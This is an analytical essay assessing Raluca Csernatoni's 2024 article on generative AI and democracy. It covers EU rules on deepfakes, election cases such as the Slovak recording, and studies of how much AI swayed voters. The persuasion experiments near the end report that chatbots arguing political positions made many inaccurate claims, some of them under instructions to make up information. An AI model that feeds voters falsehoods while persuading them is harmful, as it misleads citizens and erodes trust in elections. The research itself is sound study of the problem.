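# Raluca Csernatoni on whether democracy can survive the disruptive power of AI

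## Csernatoni's earlier work and the rules in force in 2024

Raluca Csernatoni is a scholar of international relations and a fellow at Carnegie Europe, the Brussels centre of the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. On 18 December 2024 she published *Can Democracy Survive the Disruptive Power of AI?*, an article about generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns in its training data. She argues that this technology helps malicious actors manipulate voters, and that governments cannot leave the response to technology companies. She had already written about AI twice that year, and the European Union (EU) had adopted two laws relevant to the problem.

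Csernatoni works on European security and defence, with a focus on emerging technologies, according to her Carnegie Europe staff profile, *Raluca Csernatoni*. She is also a professor at the Brussels School of Governance and teaches at Central European University, where she took her doctorate. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US philanthropy, supported the December article. Several of her other pieces came out of EU Cyber Direct, an EU-financed project on cyber diplomacy in which she leads the work on new technologies. This funding does not seem to have made her deferential to the EU. In a January 2024 commentary for the project, she openly doubted that the EU had the influence to shape global rules on AI.

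### What had changed by 2024

Convincing forgeries once took skill and time. In 2022 OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 and then the chatbot ChatGPT, which let people with no training produce realistic pictures and fluent text in seconds. Csernatoni puts the output of text-to-image programs at more than 15 billion pictures since 2022, and at an average of 34 million a day since the launch of DALL-E 2. At that rate 15 billion pictures take a little over 14 months, so the count appears to stop around the middle of 2023, and the total when she wrote was probably a good deal higher. The count also covers pictures of every kind, most of which presumably had nothing to do with politics. The figures are good evidence that synthetic images had become easy to make, but they don't show how many reached voters.

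In her January 2024 commentary, *How the EU Can Navigate the Geopolitics of AI*, Csernatoni expected billions of people to vote that year and warned that generative AI would cast doubt on the legitimacy of the results by amplifying falsehoods. The warning is one sentence in a piece mostly about rivalry between the United States, China and the EU, and she gives no evidence for it there.

Csernatoni worries that fakes will make people stop believing election outcomes, which could happen even if no fake ever persuaded anyone. She does not predict that fakes will change how people vote. A researcher testing her claim would therefore measure public confidence in elections rather than shifts in voting intention.

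The same commentary contains an early version of a theme she expanded in later work. A few companies (she names Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic) hold much of the computing power that advanced AI needs. She saw a risk that this would let them control critical infrastructure, turn data into a commodity and monopolise talent.

### Whom the stories about AI serve

Csernatoni's longest piece of that year, *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024), is more sceptical in tone. In the paper, which the McGovern Foundation also supported, she examines what she calls "narratives of AI power and disruption". Narratives of power present AI as an instrument of statecraft and the prize in an arms race, while narratives of disruption present it as a radical break with the past that brings either economic utopia or human extinction. She argues that both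 have an air of inevitability, and she wants readers to ask whom each story serves and what political realities it helps to create.

She argues that such stories have effects whether or not they are accurate. If officials believe in an arms race, they may cut corners on safety and delay regulation for fear of falling behind, and so bring about the race they feared. The stories also influence where money and attention go. She cites a Carnegie colleague, Matt O'Shaughnessy, who had argued that hype about superintelligence could distract policymakers from more pressing harms. She also draws on the political scientist Charmaine Chua, who argues that the vagueness of the word "disruption" helps those who want to present an economic crisis as a technical problem that the market can solve. Csernatoni finds the same vagueness in the European Commission's definition of a disruptive technology as one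 that induces a radical rather than an incremental change. The definition does not specify what changes or for whom.

Her remedy is to debunk exaggerated claims and concentrate on tangible risks. The paper could be clearer here, because at one point she calls for debunking these narratives "whether they are true or false", but nobody can debunk a true claim. A warning can also be sound even if a company profits from it. The more defensible reading is that she proposes two separate checks, one on the interests behind a claim and one on the evidence for it. Her treatment of extinction risk fits this reading, because she asks first for more concrete evidence and then for an account of where the idea came from and whom it serves.

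She sometimes uses the language she criticises. The March paper opens by describing AI as a "transformative force" and closes by suggesting that a détente in the AI race may be crucial to humanity's long-term safety. The title of the December article goes further, because "the Disruptive Power of AI" combines the two words she had told readers to distrust nine months earlier. A title is a minor matter, and editors often help choose it. But it is fair to apply her March test to her own claims about elections, by asking what the evidence is and who gains if the public believes them.

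The March paper also shows why she looks to legislation. In February 2024, twenty companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X, had signed a voluntary accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Csernatoni welcomed the acknowledgement of harm but called the principles generic and reactive, and complained that the signatories had not properly defined the content they promised to act against. In her view, technology firms predictably prefer voluntary principles or soft rules to binding law.

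### Deepfakes, disinformation and foreign interference

The law attaches duties to some of these terms and not to others, so their definitions matter. In ordinary use, a deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio clip or video that shows a person doing or saying something they did not. Csernatoni defines the word as images and videos of people, but also uses it for audio clips. The AI Act's definition, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is broader. Under it, a "deep fake" may resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, provided that it would falsely appear authentic or truthful. An invented video of a burning polling station could therefore qualify even if it showed no recognisable face.

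Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. Misinformation is such content spread without that intent, as when a voter passes on a fake in good faith. The same item can be either, depending on whether the person sharing it means to deceive, and Csernatoni tends to use the two words together.

Csernatoni quotes the definition of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) used by the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. It describes FIMI as a pattern of behaviour that threatens, or could harm, values, procedures and political processes, and that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated. Because the definition concerns conduct, the content does not have to be false. A foreign government that used thousands of fake accounts to push an accurate but damaging story could meet it. A domestic politician who lied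 about a rival would be spreading disinformation but not FIMI.

### The Digital Services Act

The law with the most direct bearing on elections in 2024 was the Digital Services Act (DSA), which Csernatoni does not name in the December article. It regulates services that carry content, including online platforms. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) defines an online platform as a service, such as a social network, that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public at their request. The strictest duties fall on very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties took effect for the first 19 such services at the end of August 2023, so they applied throughout the 2024 election year.

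Article 34 obliges these companies to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning and use of their services, including "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Article 35 obliges them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. Suppose a video platform concludes that its recommendation system could push a fabricated clip of a candidate to millions of people in the last days of a campaign. The company must act, but it has considerable freedom in choosing how. It might change the ranking, label the clip, or hire moderators who speak the language. Independent auditors check compliance, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

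The DSA requires platforms to address the risk they create when they spread disinformation widely, but it does not outlaw disinformation as such. Platforms must also weigh their measures against freedom of expression.

In April 2024 officials set out what they expected in practice, in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). They recommended that companies:

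- consider a dedicated team for each election, with local knowledge and language skills;
- have safeguards working one to six months before an electoral period, and keep them for at least a month afterwards;
- limit the amplification of deceptive AI content by their recommendation systems;
- label deepfakes clearly, and make sure that the label survives when other users share the content.

These are recommendations, but a company that chose other measures would have to show that they met the binding duty in Article 35. Outsiders may find it hard to judge whether they did.

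### The AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems and the businesses and public bodies that build or use them, with stricter rules for riskier systems. Most systems carry few or no obligations. When the European Commission drafted the law, it estimated that about 85% of systems would face no requirements (European Commission, 2025).

| Tier | What falls into it | Main rule | Start date first set |
|---|---|---|---|
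| Prohibited | Certain systems that manipulate behaviour or exploit vulnerabilities; social scoring | Ban | 2 February 2025 |
| High risk | Systems intended to influence an election result or how people vote, among many others | Risk assessment and further safeguards before sale | 2 August 2026 for election systems |
| Transparency | Chatbots, generators of synthetic content, deepfakes | Notice, marking and disclosure | 2 August 2026 |
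| Minimal risk | Everything else | No specific requirements | None |

The high-risk tier addresses a concern close to Csernatoni's. The European Commission's *Recital 62* justifies it by referring to undue external interference with the right to vote and to harm to democracy. The tier covers systems intended to sway elections and exempts tools that voters never meet directly, such as software for campaign logistics. Much of the misuse that worries her probably falls outside it, because using a general-purpose chatbot to write propaganda does not make the chatbot a system intended to sway elections. The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models on which such chatbots run, including risk assessments for the most powerful.

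Article 50 is the part of the AI Act that deals most directly with synthetic content. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act*, it sets duties for two groups. The first is providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. They must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format so that software can detect their origin, for example by watermarking, which puts a detectable signal into the content. The marks must be effective and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", and systems that merely assist with standard editing are exempt.

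Deployers, those who use an AI system professionally, must disclose that an image, audio clip or video is a deepfake no later than when a person first encounters it. For evidently artistic or satirical works, a notice that does not spoil the work is enough. Deployers must also disclose that text on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

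The duty to label deepfakes does not cover everyone who makes them, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission has since confirmed, in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, that a private individual who makes deepfakes and posts them on social media is outside the Act. A foreign influence operation would hardly count as personal activity, but its staff are unlikely to label their own forgeries, even with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The marking duty is more promising because it does not rely on the user's honesty, though it works only if the mark survives and the provider obeys EU law.

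*What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024), a paper on image processing and the law, found the transparency duties unclear and difficult to comply with. Ordinary photo editing is hard to classify because the marking duty depends on whether a system has "substantially" altered the original.

The two laws were meant to work together, with providers marking synthetic content, platforms detecting the marks, and users seeing a label. In 2024 marking was still voluntary. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (EU Monitor, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024), but Article 50, which requires the marks, would not apply until 2 August 2026 (*Article 113*, a copy of the provision published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The EU later gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. When Csernatoni's article appeared, even the Act's outright bans were still some weeks from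 taking effect.

The DSA was therefore the law officials could use. On 17 December 2024, the day before Csernatoni published her piece, the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over election risks. The textbook chapter *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections* reproduces the announcement.

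## The December 2024 article: the argument and the proposals

Csernatoni says little about EU law in her December article. She gives the AI Act one sentence, on the duties of AI providers and deployers to make synthetic content transparent and traceable, and does not discuss the DSA. Most of the article is an argument about how fakes that are cheap to make could weaken a democracy, followed by a long list of remedies. The argument has five steps, and she words the early ones more firmly than the later ones.

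| Step | How she words it | Evidence she offers |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can make convincing fakes cheaply | Asserts it | Image counts; fakes from several election campaigns |
| Social media algorithms spread them | Asserts it | Audio clips that spread before fact-checkers exposed them; suspicions about TikTok in Romania |
| People struggle to tell real from fake | Asserts it | An inference from the trouble that experts have |
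| Voters become confused and cynical about elections | Hedges ("will likely") | None specific to this step |
| Distrust makes a society easier for foreign powers to manipulate | Hedges ("could") | Research on states that experiment with generative AI |

Few people would dispute that convincing fakes have become cheap to make, but how much algorithms help spread them is less certain. Platforms generally rank posts by the reactions they expect, which favours startling material, including many political fakes. But Csernatoni gives no figures on how often platforms recommended fakes, or on whether fakes spread further than ordinary posts. The fake audio clips she mentions, of the British prime minister Keir Starmer and the Slovak opposition leader Michal Šimečka, did spread quickly, but users can also spread a clip by passing it on themselves.

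Csernatoni argues that if news organisations, government agencies and technology companies find it difficult to tell real from fake, the public can hardly do better. This is plausible for the best fakes, but much political AI content is not meant to pass as real. Merica and Swenson (2024), in *Many political AI deepfakes are totally cartoonish*, describe a video from the US campaign in which Donald Trump rides a cat while holding an assault rifle. Csernatoni's own Argentine example, in which both leading presidential candidates mocked each other with AI-made posters, also seems closer to caricature than to forgery. Such images can still do harm without being mistaken for photographs. Merica and Swenson report that cartoonish pictures of pets helped to spread a false story about Haitian migrants in Springfield, Ohio.

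Csernatoni then predicts two effects on voters and treats them together. The first is that voters form false impressions of candidates, which requires the fakes to fool them. The second is cynicism about the whole electoral process, which she had warned of in January 2024 and which can grow even if the fakes fool no one. George and Klaus (2026) report in *AI and Democracy* that only 8% of Californians polled in the summer of 2025 were very confident that they could tell real content from fake online. The poll question measured confidence rather than skill. Such low confidence would be expected if cynicism were growing, but it does not show that people trusted elections less as a result.

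Csernatoni moves from distrust to foreign manipulation by arguing that AI-driven campaigns could tip close elections, influence turnout or sway key groups of voters. Her evidence is that states including Iran, Russia and Venezuela are experimenting with generative AI for such purposes. This shows intent, but not whether the attempts work or whether they work better in societies that have lost trust. She seems to see this gap, because she allows that the impact will probably depend on how politicians and platforms use the content, and that many variables affect how people receive it. The heading above that passage, "Democracies Under Siege From AI", conveys much more certainty than these qualifications support.

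### Four of her examples

The figures of 15 billion images and 34 million a day come from Everypixel's *People Are Creating an Average of 34 Million Images Per Day*, a blog post first published in August 2023, about sixteen months before Csernatoni used them. Her sentence could be misread as saying that DALL-E 2 alone produced 34 million images a day. That figure is the combined daily average for all the main image generators since DALL-E 2 came out, and OpenAI put DALL-E 2's own output at about 2 million a day. The 15 billion total is a rough estimate. More than 11 billion of those images come from models that users had uploaded to three websites, and Everypixel arrived at that number largely by assuming that people used those models much as they used Midjourney, another image generator.

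Her Turkish example is weaker. She writes that a presidential candidate withdrew in May 2023 after "explicit AI-generated videos" had spread widely online. The candidate, Muharrem İnce, was himself the source of the claim that the footage was fake. Duvar English's *İnce withdraws from presidential race three days left to elections* quotes him as saying that someone had taken an image from an Israeli pornographic site and "montaged my head" onto it. Ordinary editing software can do that. Meyer (2023), in *Turkey’s deepfake-influenced election spells trouble*, treats both the tape and the deepfake as allegations. AI Incident Database's *Turkey Elections* (2023), a copy of an article from the news site Al-Monitor, describes the recording as "quickly shown to be a fake", but does not state who showed this or that AI was involved. None of these accounts cites a forensic examination.

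It is also unclear how much the video contributed to his withdrawal. İnce complained of 45 days of character assassination, but he also said he was leaving so that the main opposition would have no excuse if it lost. He was polling under 2% by Meyer's account, and some of his party's parliamentary candidates had already deserted him for the main opposition.

Another video from the same campaign shows how loosely people used the word "deepfake". At a rally, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan showed footage in which a leader of the PKK, a banned Kurdish militant group, appeared to clap along to the opposition's campaign song. Elci (2023) called it a deepfake in *AI content is meddling in Turkey's election*. Fact-checkers at the German broadcaster DW found that someone had simply joined two unrelated videos. A rule that covered only AI-generated material might not have applied to it.

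Csernatoni's claim that Democrats posted AI-made pictures of Trump's arrest is better supported, since Merica and Swenson also report it. But the best-known set came from Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, rather than from a party. He made the images with Midjourney in March 2023 and said in his Twitter thread that they were AI-generated, according to Lajka and Marcelo (2023), in *That photo of Trump being tackled by police isn’t what you think*. Others then reposted them without the explanation, and one Instagram post that presented some of them as genuine drew more than 79,000 likes. This history supports her argument better than the version she gives, because it shows that an accurate label was lost as soon as other people shared the images.

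Her last example, California's Digital Content Provenance Standards bill, is out of date. She describes it as a pending proposal that would require watermarks and could set a standard for others. CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024) lists the bill as failed and shows that it was moved to the inactive file on 31 August 2024, three and a half months before she wrote. By then the legislature had also replaced the watermark requirement with a broader duty to attach provenance data, which records where a file came from.

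California did pass a different law on the subject, the AI Transparency Act, in September 2024, according to RFID Journal's *California’s AI Verification Law Takes Effect in January 2026* (2025). Csernatoni does not mention it. The law took effect in August 2026 after a delay, and a further act in September 2026 extended it to generators with fewer than a million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Csernatoni's forecast about California's influence has held up better than her example. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the group that drafted the EU's code on marking AI content credit the Californian law with an "instrumental role" in their work. This praise appears in a press release and may be generous, but the two sets of rules do align.

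### Knowledge, data and power

Csernatoni also worries about harm that nobody intends. Suppose a chatbot writes an article containing a mistake, several websites copy it, and a developer trains a new model on those websites. The new model repeats the mistake, and a reader who checks it finds several pages that agree. She calls such knowledge "self-referential", because it reflects the output of earlier models more than anything people have found out. She presents this as a future danger and gives no real example. She also argues that models trained on past data carry old biases forward, so relying heavily on them could narrow the range of ideas in public debate.

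Her account of demos scraping is more concrete. The term (*demos* is Greek for the people) means the continuous automated collection and analysis of citizens' digital traces, from browsing habits to social media activity, to anticipate and influence their political choices. A campaign might infer that a certain woman worries about hospital closures and seldom votes. Campaigns have long written different messages for different groups, but generative AI makes it easy to write one for her alone. Csernatoni says this makes propaganda more effective and harder to detect. The research she cites in support, including a NewsGuard test in which chatbots repeated Russian disinformation, does not test whether messages built on personal data persuade people.

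George and Klaus, who thank Csernatoni for her feedback on their paper, use the same term for "broad listening" tools, which help politicians take in what very large numbers of people are saying. They consider these tools promising. The data may be much the same in both cases. The important difference is whether a politician uses the data to change a policy or only the way they sell it, and voters would find that hard to check.

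Csernatoni argues that deepfakes threaten women in politics much more than men, because of sexualised targeting and existing prejudice, and that they also damage public trust in women's leadership. She offers no figures or cases for this, and the one sexual fake in her article concerns a man, İnce. George and Klaus describe the same pattern and add that such attacks can discourage women from standing for office at all, an effect that election results would not reveal.

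She then says that China exports "digital authoritarianism" by selling cheap digital infrastructure to other governments through its Digital Silk Road programme. She lists Bangladesh, Colombia, Ethiopia, Guatemala, the Philippines and Thailand as places where it can be seen. The list is hard to assess because she does not say what each government bought or did with it, and a country can buy Chinese equipment without adopting Chinese methods of rule. George and Klaus give a more specific case, reporting calls for sanctions on the Chinese firm Tiandy after Iran used its technology for repression. Such surveillance relies mostly on recognising faces and tracking people, though, so it differs from the generative AI with which her argument began.

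The last of these claims is that Western technology companies have a near-monopoly in AI. Csernatoni argues that because they also own social media platforms and data analytics, and decide what to moderate, they have an outsize influence on public debate. She had worried about concentrated computing power in her January 2024 commentary, and here she extends that worry to speech. Her example is TikTok, which is odd because it had a Chinese owner. This suggests that she is mainly concerned about private control over what people see, wherever the company comes from.

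### The remedies and their difficulties

Csernatoni's central proposal is binding law. She thinks self-regulation has already proved insufficient for social media, and she wants governments to hold corporations legally and financially accountable for synthetic content. She also favours common standards across countries and laws aimed at election deepfakes. She concedes that enforcement is difficult, because officials cannot easily punish the maker of a fake they cannot detect or trace.

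Csernatoni does not address which corporation should be liable. A user may create a fake with one company's generator and post it on another's platform. The generator's company can refuse certain requests, and OpenAI reports that it rejected hundreds of thousands for images of political candidates. The platform has to find the fake among everything its users upload, so the same liability rule probably would not suit both companies.

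Csernatoni writes that a visible watermark is transparent but may spoil an artist's work, while a hidden one is subtler but easier to tamper with. The only hidden marks she describes are metadata, which is stored in the file alongside the picture and is lost in a screenshot. Developers can also build a signal into the pixels, which is harder to lose by accident. Legislators can provide for both visible and hidden marks. California now requires providers to include hidden marks and to offer users a visible one, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI disclosure rules become operative* (2026).

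She admits that watermarks still have problems with accuracy and robustness, and later evidence gives little reason for more optimism. George and Klaus conclude from the research that company monitoring and watermarking have had "limited effectiveness". They cite New York Times reporting that Meta's platforms marked little of the AI-made content in a recent Indian election. The platforms failed to apply the marks, so this is weak evidence of how well marks would last if everyone used them.

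Hyperdimensional's *California's Other Big AI Bill*, a critique of the failed Californian proposal, raises the more basic objection that watermarking standards mostly fail against people who intend to deceive. A forger can try to strip the mark or use a generator that never adds one. Marks seem most useful for people like Higgins, who did not want to hide how he made his pictures. Compulsory marking began in California and the EU only in August 2026, so it is too early to say how much it will change.

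Provenance tools let the makers of genuine content prove where it came from. Csernatoni mentions Microsoft's Content Integrity tools, which political campaigns can already use, and concedes that few people know about such systems. Henry Ajder, a deepfake specialist whom Elci interviewed, pointed out that if some real content lacks a certificate, people can dismiss it as fake when that suits them. The failed Californian bill would have made large platforms label any file without readable provenance data, including many authentic photographs, as having "unknown provenance".

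Csernatoni trusts detection less than any other remedy. Forgers often improve faster than detectors, trained experts make mistakes, and developers keep many tools private so that extremists and foreign adversaries cannot learn to evade them. She warns that software can create misplaced confidence, and she objects to turning ordinary people into "digital Sherlocks". Yet she also suggests requiring platforms to use detection software. These positions are compatible if platforms treat a detector's result as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, but she doesn't explain how that would work.

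She also suggests that platforms slow the circulation of content, and does not acknowledge any difficulty with this. An advantage of the idea is that a platform that limited rapid resharing would not need to decide what was true. But it would delay accurate news as well as fakes, which could matter a great deal in the last days of a campaign.

Her educational proposals begin with prebunking, which means showing people manipulation techniques before they meet them. Her main example is a Google campaign of short, neutral videos about tactics such as scapegoating and taking material out of context. It draws on inoculation theory, a Cold War idea that prior exposure to propaganda techniques builds resistance to them. Csernatoni describes the campaign's aims but gives no results. George and Klaus list it among current efforts in 2026, also without results, so neither work gives a reason to think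 the campaign changes what people believe or share during an election. A useful test would have to follow viewers for weeks and check that they had not simply become suspicious of everything, which would feed the cynicism she fears. It is also slightly awkward that Google is one of the companies whose influence on public debate she criticises.

Csernatoni presents Finland as a model for AI education. She says national programmes like Finland's could build critical thinking as well as technical skill, but offers no evidence that they have made voters harder to mislead. George and Klaus note that China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have also mandated AI teaching in schools nationwide. Teaching students to use AI is evidently compatible with authoritarian government, so any benefit to democracy from the Finnish approach would have to come from teaching critical thinking.

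Csernatoni concludes that without a combination of governance, technical and educational measures, societies "will remain vulnerable to domestic extremists and foreign adversaries". This implies that democracy can survive if governments and companies act, but she never answers the question in her title with a yes or a no. She also does not say which measures matter most or how much would be enough.

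### AI's uses for democracy

The article can be criticised for leaving out most of what AI might do for democracy. Csernatoni acknowledges AI's potential for "innovation and creativity" and sees some promise in using AI against AI, but goes no further. George and Klaus describe election officials who translate voting information into many languages, and a project in Bowling Green, Kentucky, that used AI to find points of agreement among residents on issues such as roads and traffic. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, suggest that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, could help citizens to understand complicated issues, detect manipulation and organise against powerful institutions. Someone who read only Csernatoni might support restrictions that also blocked these uses. In her defence, she set out to write about a threat, and the evidence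 for the benefits is no stronger than her evidence for the harms. George and Klaus say that much of the work on citizen deliberation is at an early stage and that its effects have been little documented outside small experiments. Lazar and Cuéllar think that agents could also worsen every existing weakness of democracy, and that citizens cannot hand over its core functions, such as setting the agenda and making the final choice, without losing what makes them worthwhile.

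## What elections and experiments have shown about AI manipulation

Csernatoni's article appeared at the end of a year in which more than 60 countries had voted, so people could already check some of her claims. Showing that AI manipulated an election requires evidence that a fake existed, that enough voters saw it, and that some of them voted differently as a result. Loss of trust is a separate question. There is plenty of evidence that people used AI in campaigns and some evidence of how widely particular fakes spread, but very little on whether they changed votes or reduced trust.

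### Reviews of the 2024 elections

The most systematic of these reviews is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and judged that 39 of the 78 involved no intent to deceive. For each of the other 39, they estimated that a similar fake made without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a US count in which "cheap fakes", such as misleadingly edited clips, outnumbered AI-generated content by seven to one.

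The database contains only cases that somebody noticed and reported. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that many may be missing, although a similar list by the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries. Counting cases also gives a fake seen by fifty people the same weight as one seen by millions, and it doesn't show whether any votes changed. The cost estimate shows that a forger could have made any one of these fakes without AI, but not that a forger could have made thousands, or held a separate conversation with each voter.

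Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the effect was small because people look for claims that fit what they already believe, so additional fakes compete for the attention of the same partisans. If they are right, this weakens an early step in Csernatoni's argument, because a crude fake would work about as well as a convincing one.

Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler also found little effect in an October analysis for the Munich Security Conference (2024). They reviewed known cases up to September, compared election results with polls, and saw no clear sign that AI had swung a vote. The comparison could detect only a large effect, because polls are often wrong by a few points. And if a poll was taken after a fake had spread, it would already include any effect the fake had. Carr and Köhler partly credit regulation, including the AI Act, but that law can hardly have helped much, since its transparency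 duties did not yet apply.

The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, held an expert panel in November 2024. Farooq and de Vreese (2024) report in *Generative AI and Disinformation in 2024 Elections* that the speakers saw AI as amplifying existing problems such as polarisation. One speaker described the deepfakes in Croatia's campaign as generally poor, but worried that platforms had not labelled them. The panel took no measurements, so its report is informed opinion. The report and the Munich analysis both came before Romania annulled its presidential election in December 2024.

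Fear of the consequences may have kept some people from using AI to deceive voters. In January 2024, up to 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the audio took 20 minutes and cost one dollar to make, but the consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it for promotion, to limit legal trouble and damage to their reputations. This suggests that the calm of 2024 depended partly on the sort of accountability Csernatoni wants, though a foreign intelligence service has less to fear from a fine or a damaged reputation.

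### The Slovak recording

Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023 is the best-known case of people attributing an election result to a deepfake. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said that a digitally altered video "swung" the vote. In the recording, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss how to rig the election. Both denied that the conversation took place.

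In *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, the Slovak journalist Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reconstructed how the deepfake recording spread on 28 September, as a two-day ban on election coverage began. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a pro-Russian former justice minister, shared it on Telegram, where it got about 13,000 views. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook at around three o'clock. The police warned about it roughly an hour later, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP debunked it shortly before ten that evening. Marček's posts drew about 50,000 views, and one of the fact-checkers put the total at more than 100,000.

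Two days later Smer, the party of the pro-Russian populist Robert Fico, beat Progressive Slovakia by five points, although exit polls had put it behind. Some commentators thought the recording might explain the upset. However, the gap between the exit polls and the count cannot measure the recording's effect, because people answer exit polls after voting, and anyone it had persuaded to switch would have reported the new choice.

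The gap between the polls and the result probably arose because some voters avoided the pollsters. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, point to distrustful Fico supporters who would not cooperate. Tomáš Valášek, the vice-president of the losing party, gave a similar explanation in The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023).

A comparison with polls from before the recording appeared is more useful.

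| | Smer | Progressive Slovakia |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six polls completed on 24–26 September | 19.7% | 18.3% |
| Focus exit poll | 21.9% | 23.5% |
| Median exit poll | 19.1% | 20.0% |
| Official result | 23.0% | 18.0% |

Polls taken before the recording came out did not show Progressive Slovakia clearly ahead, and the party finished almost exactly where they had put it, so there is little sign that the recording drove away its supporters. But Smer gained about three points on its earlier polling average. This would fit what Veronika Hincová Frankovská, of the fact-checking group Demagog SK, suggested to The Times, that the fakes may have brought Šimečka's opponents out to vote. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* goes further and asserts that AI-generated misinformation played a key role, but it describes its own analysis as speculative.

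Other explanations fit the same numbers. The far-right party Republika fell from an average of 7.4% in those six polls to 4.75% in the election, so some of its supporters may have moved to Smer at the end of the campaign. The polls may also have understated Smer's support all along.

Smer won by about 148,000 votes out of nearly three million. To decide the result by moving voters directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, the recording would have had to move about 74,000 people, because each switch changes the gap by two votes. If the recording had 100,000 viewers, that would be most of them, and many probably never supported Šimečka. But one security specialist told The Times that hundreds of thousands had heard it, and nobody can count the copies people shared by email or private message.

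A proper test would compare similar voters who did and did not hear the recording, but nobody seems to have the data. It is reasonable to conclude that the fake spread widely and that its effect on the result is unknown. De Nadal and Jančárik argue that a long history of pro-Russian disinformation, war fatigue and low trust in institutions explain Fico's victory better. Their case is persuasive as context, but they do not measure the recording's effect either.

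### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments can isolate the effect of a persuasive message because researchers decide at random who receives it. Two large studies published in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*, tested chatbots that argue with people openly, which is a different kind of influence from a forged recording.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 British adults. Each person talked with one model about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across the experimental conditions, people who talked with a persuasive chatbot ended up 9.4 points closer to its position than people who did not. This figure measures how far opinions moved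 on the scale, not how many people changed sides. A person who moved from 20 to 30 would still disagree with the statement, only less strongly.

In the part of the study that tested persistence, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained after a month. A chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o was about 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

Giving the models personal information added less than half a point to their effect on average, which counts against the part of Csernatoni's argument that says collecting citizens' data makes AI propaganda more effective. Instructing them to use plenty of facts and evidence raised the effect much more, from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6. The personal information consisted of people's stated opinions and a few details such as age and party, so a detailed record of someone's browsing might help more. Data could also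 help a campaign decide whom to contact, which the experiment did not test.

A different result supports her worry about access. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large company's permission.

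The most persuasive settings also tended to produce more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model to check more than 466,000 claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on information and 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

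The evidence suggests that lies do not persuade better than truth. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The number of claims seems to affect persuasion, and a model that produces many claims quickly gets more of them wrong. This may not reassure voters, since they hear the errors whether or not the errors are what persuades them.

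The *Nature* study, by Hause Lin and colleagues, involved real candidates. In the US part, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around two or three points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy than personality.

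The team ran similar tests around the 2025 elections in Canada, with about 1,500 people, and Poland, with about 2,100, according to Scientific American. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that the chatbots moved opposition supporters in those two countries by up to ten points. The effect may have been larger than in the United States partly because Americans had already firmly made up their minds about Trump. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

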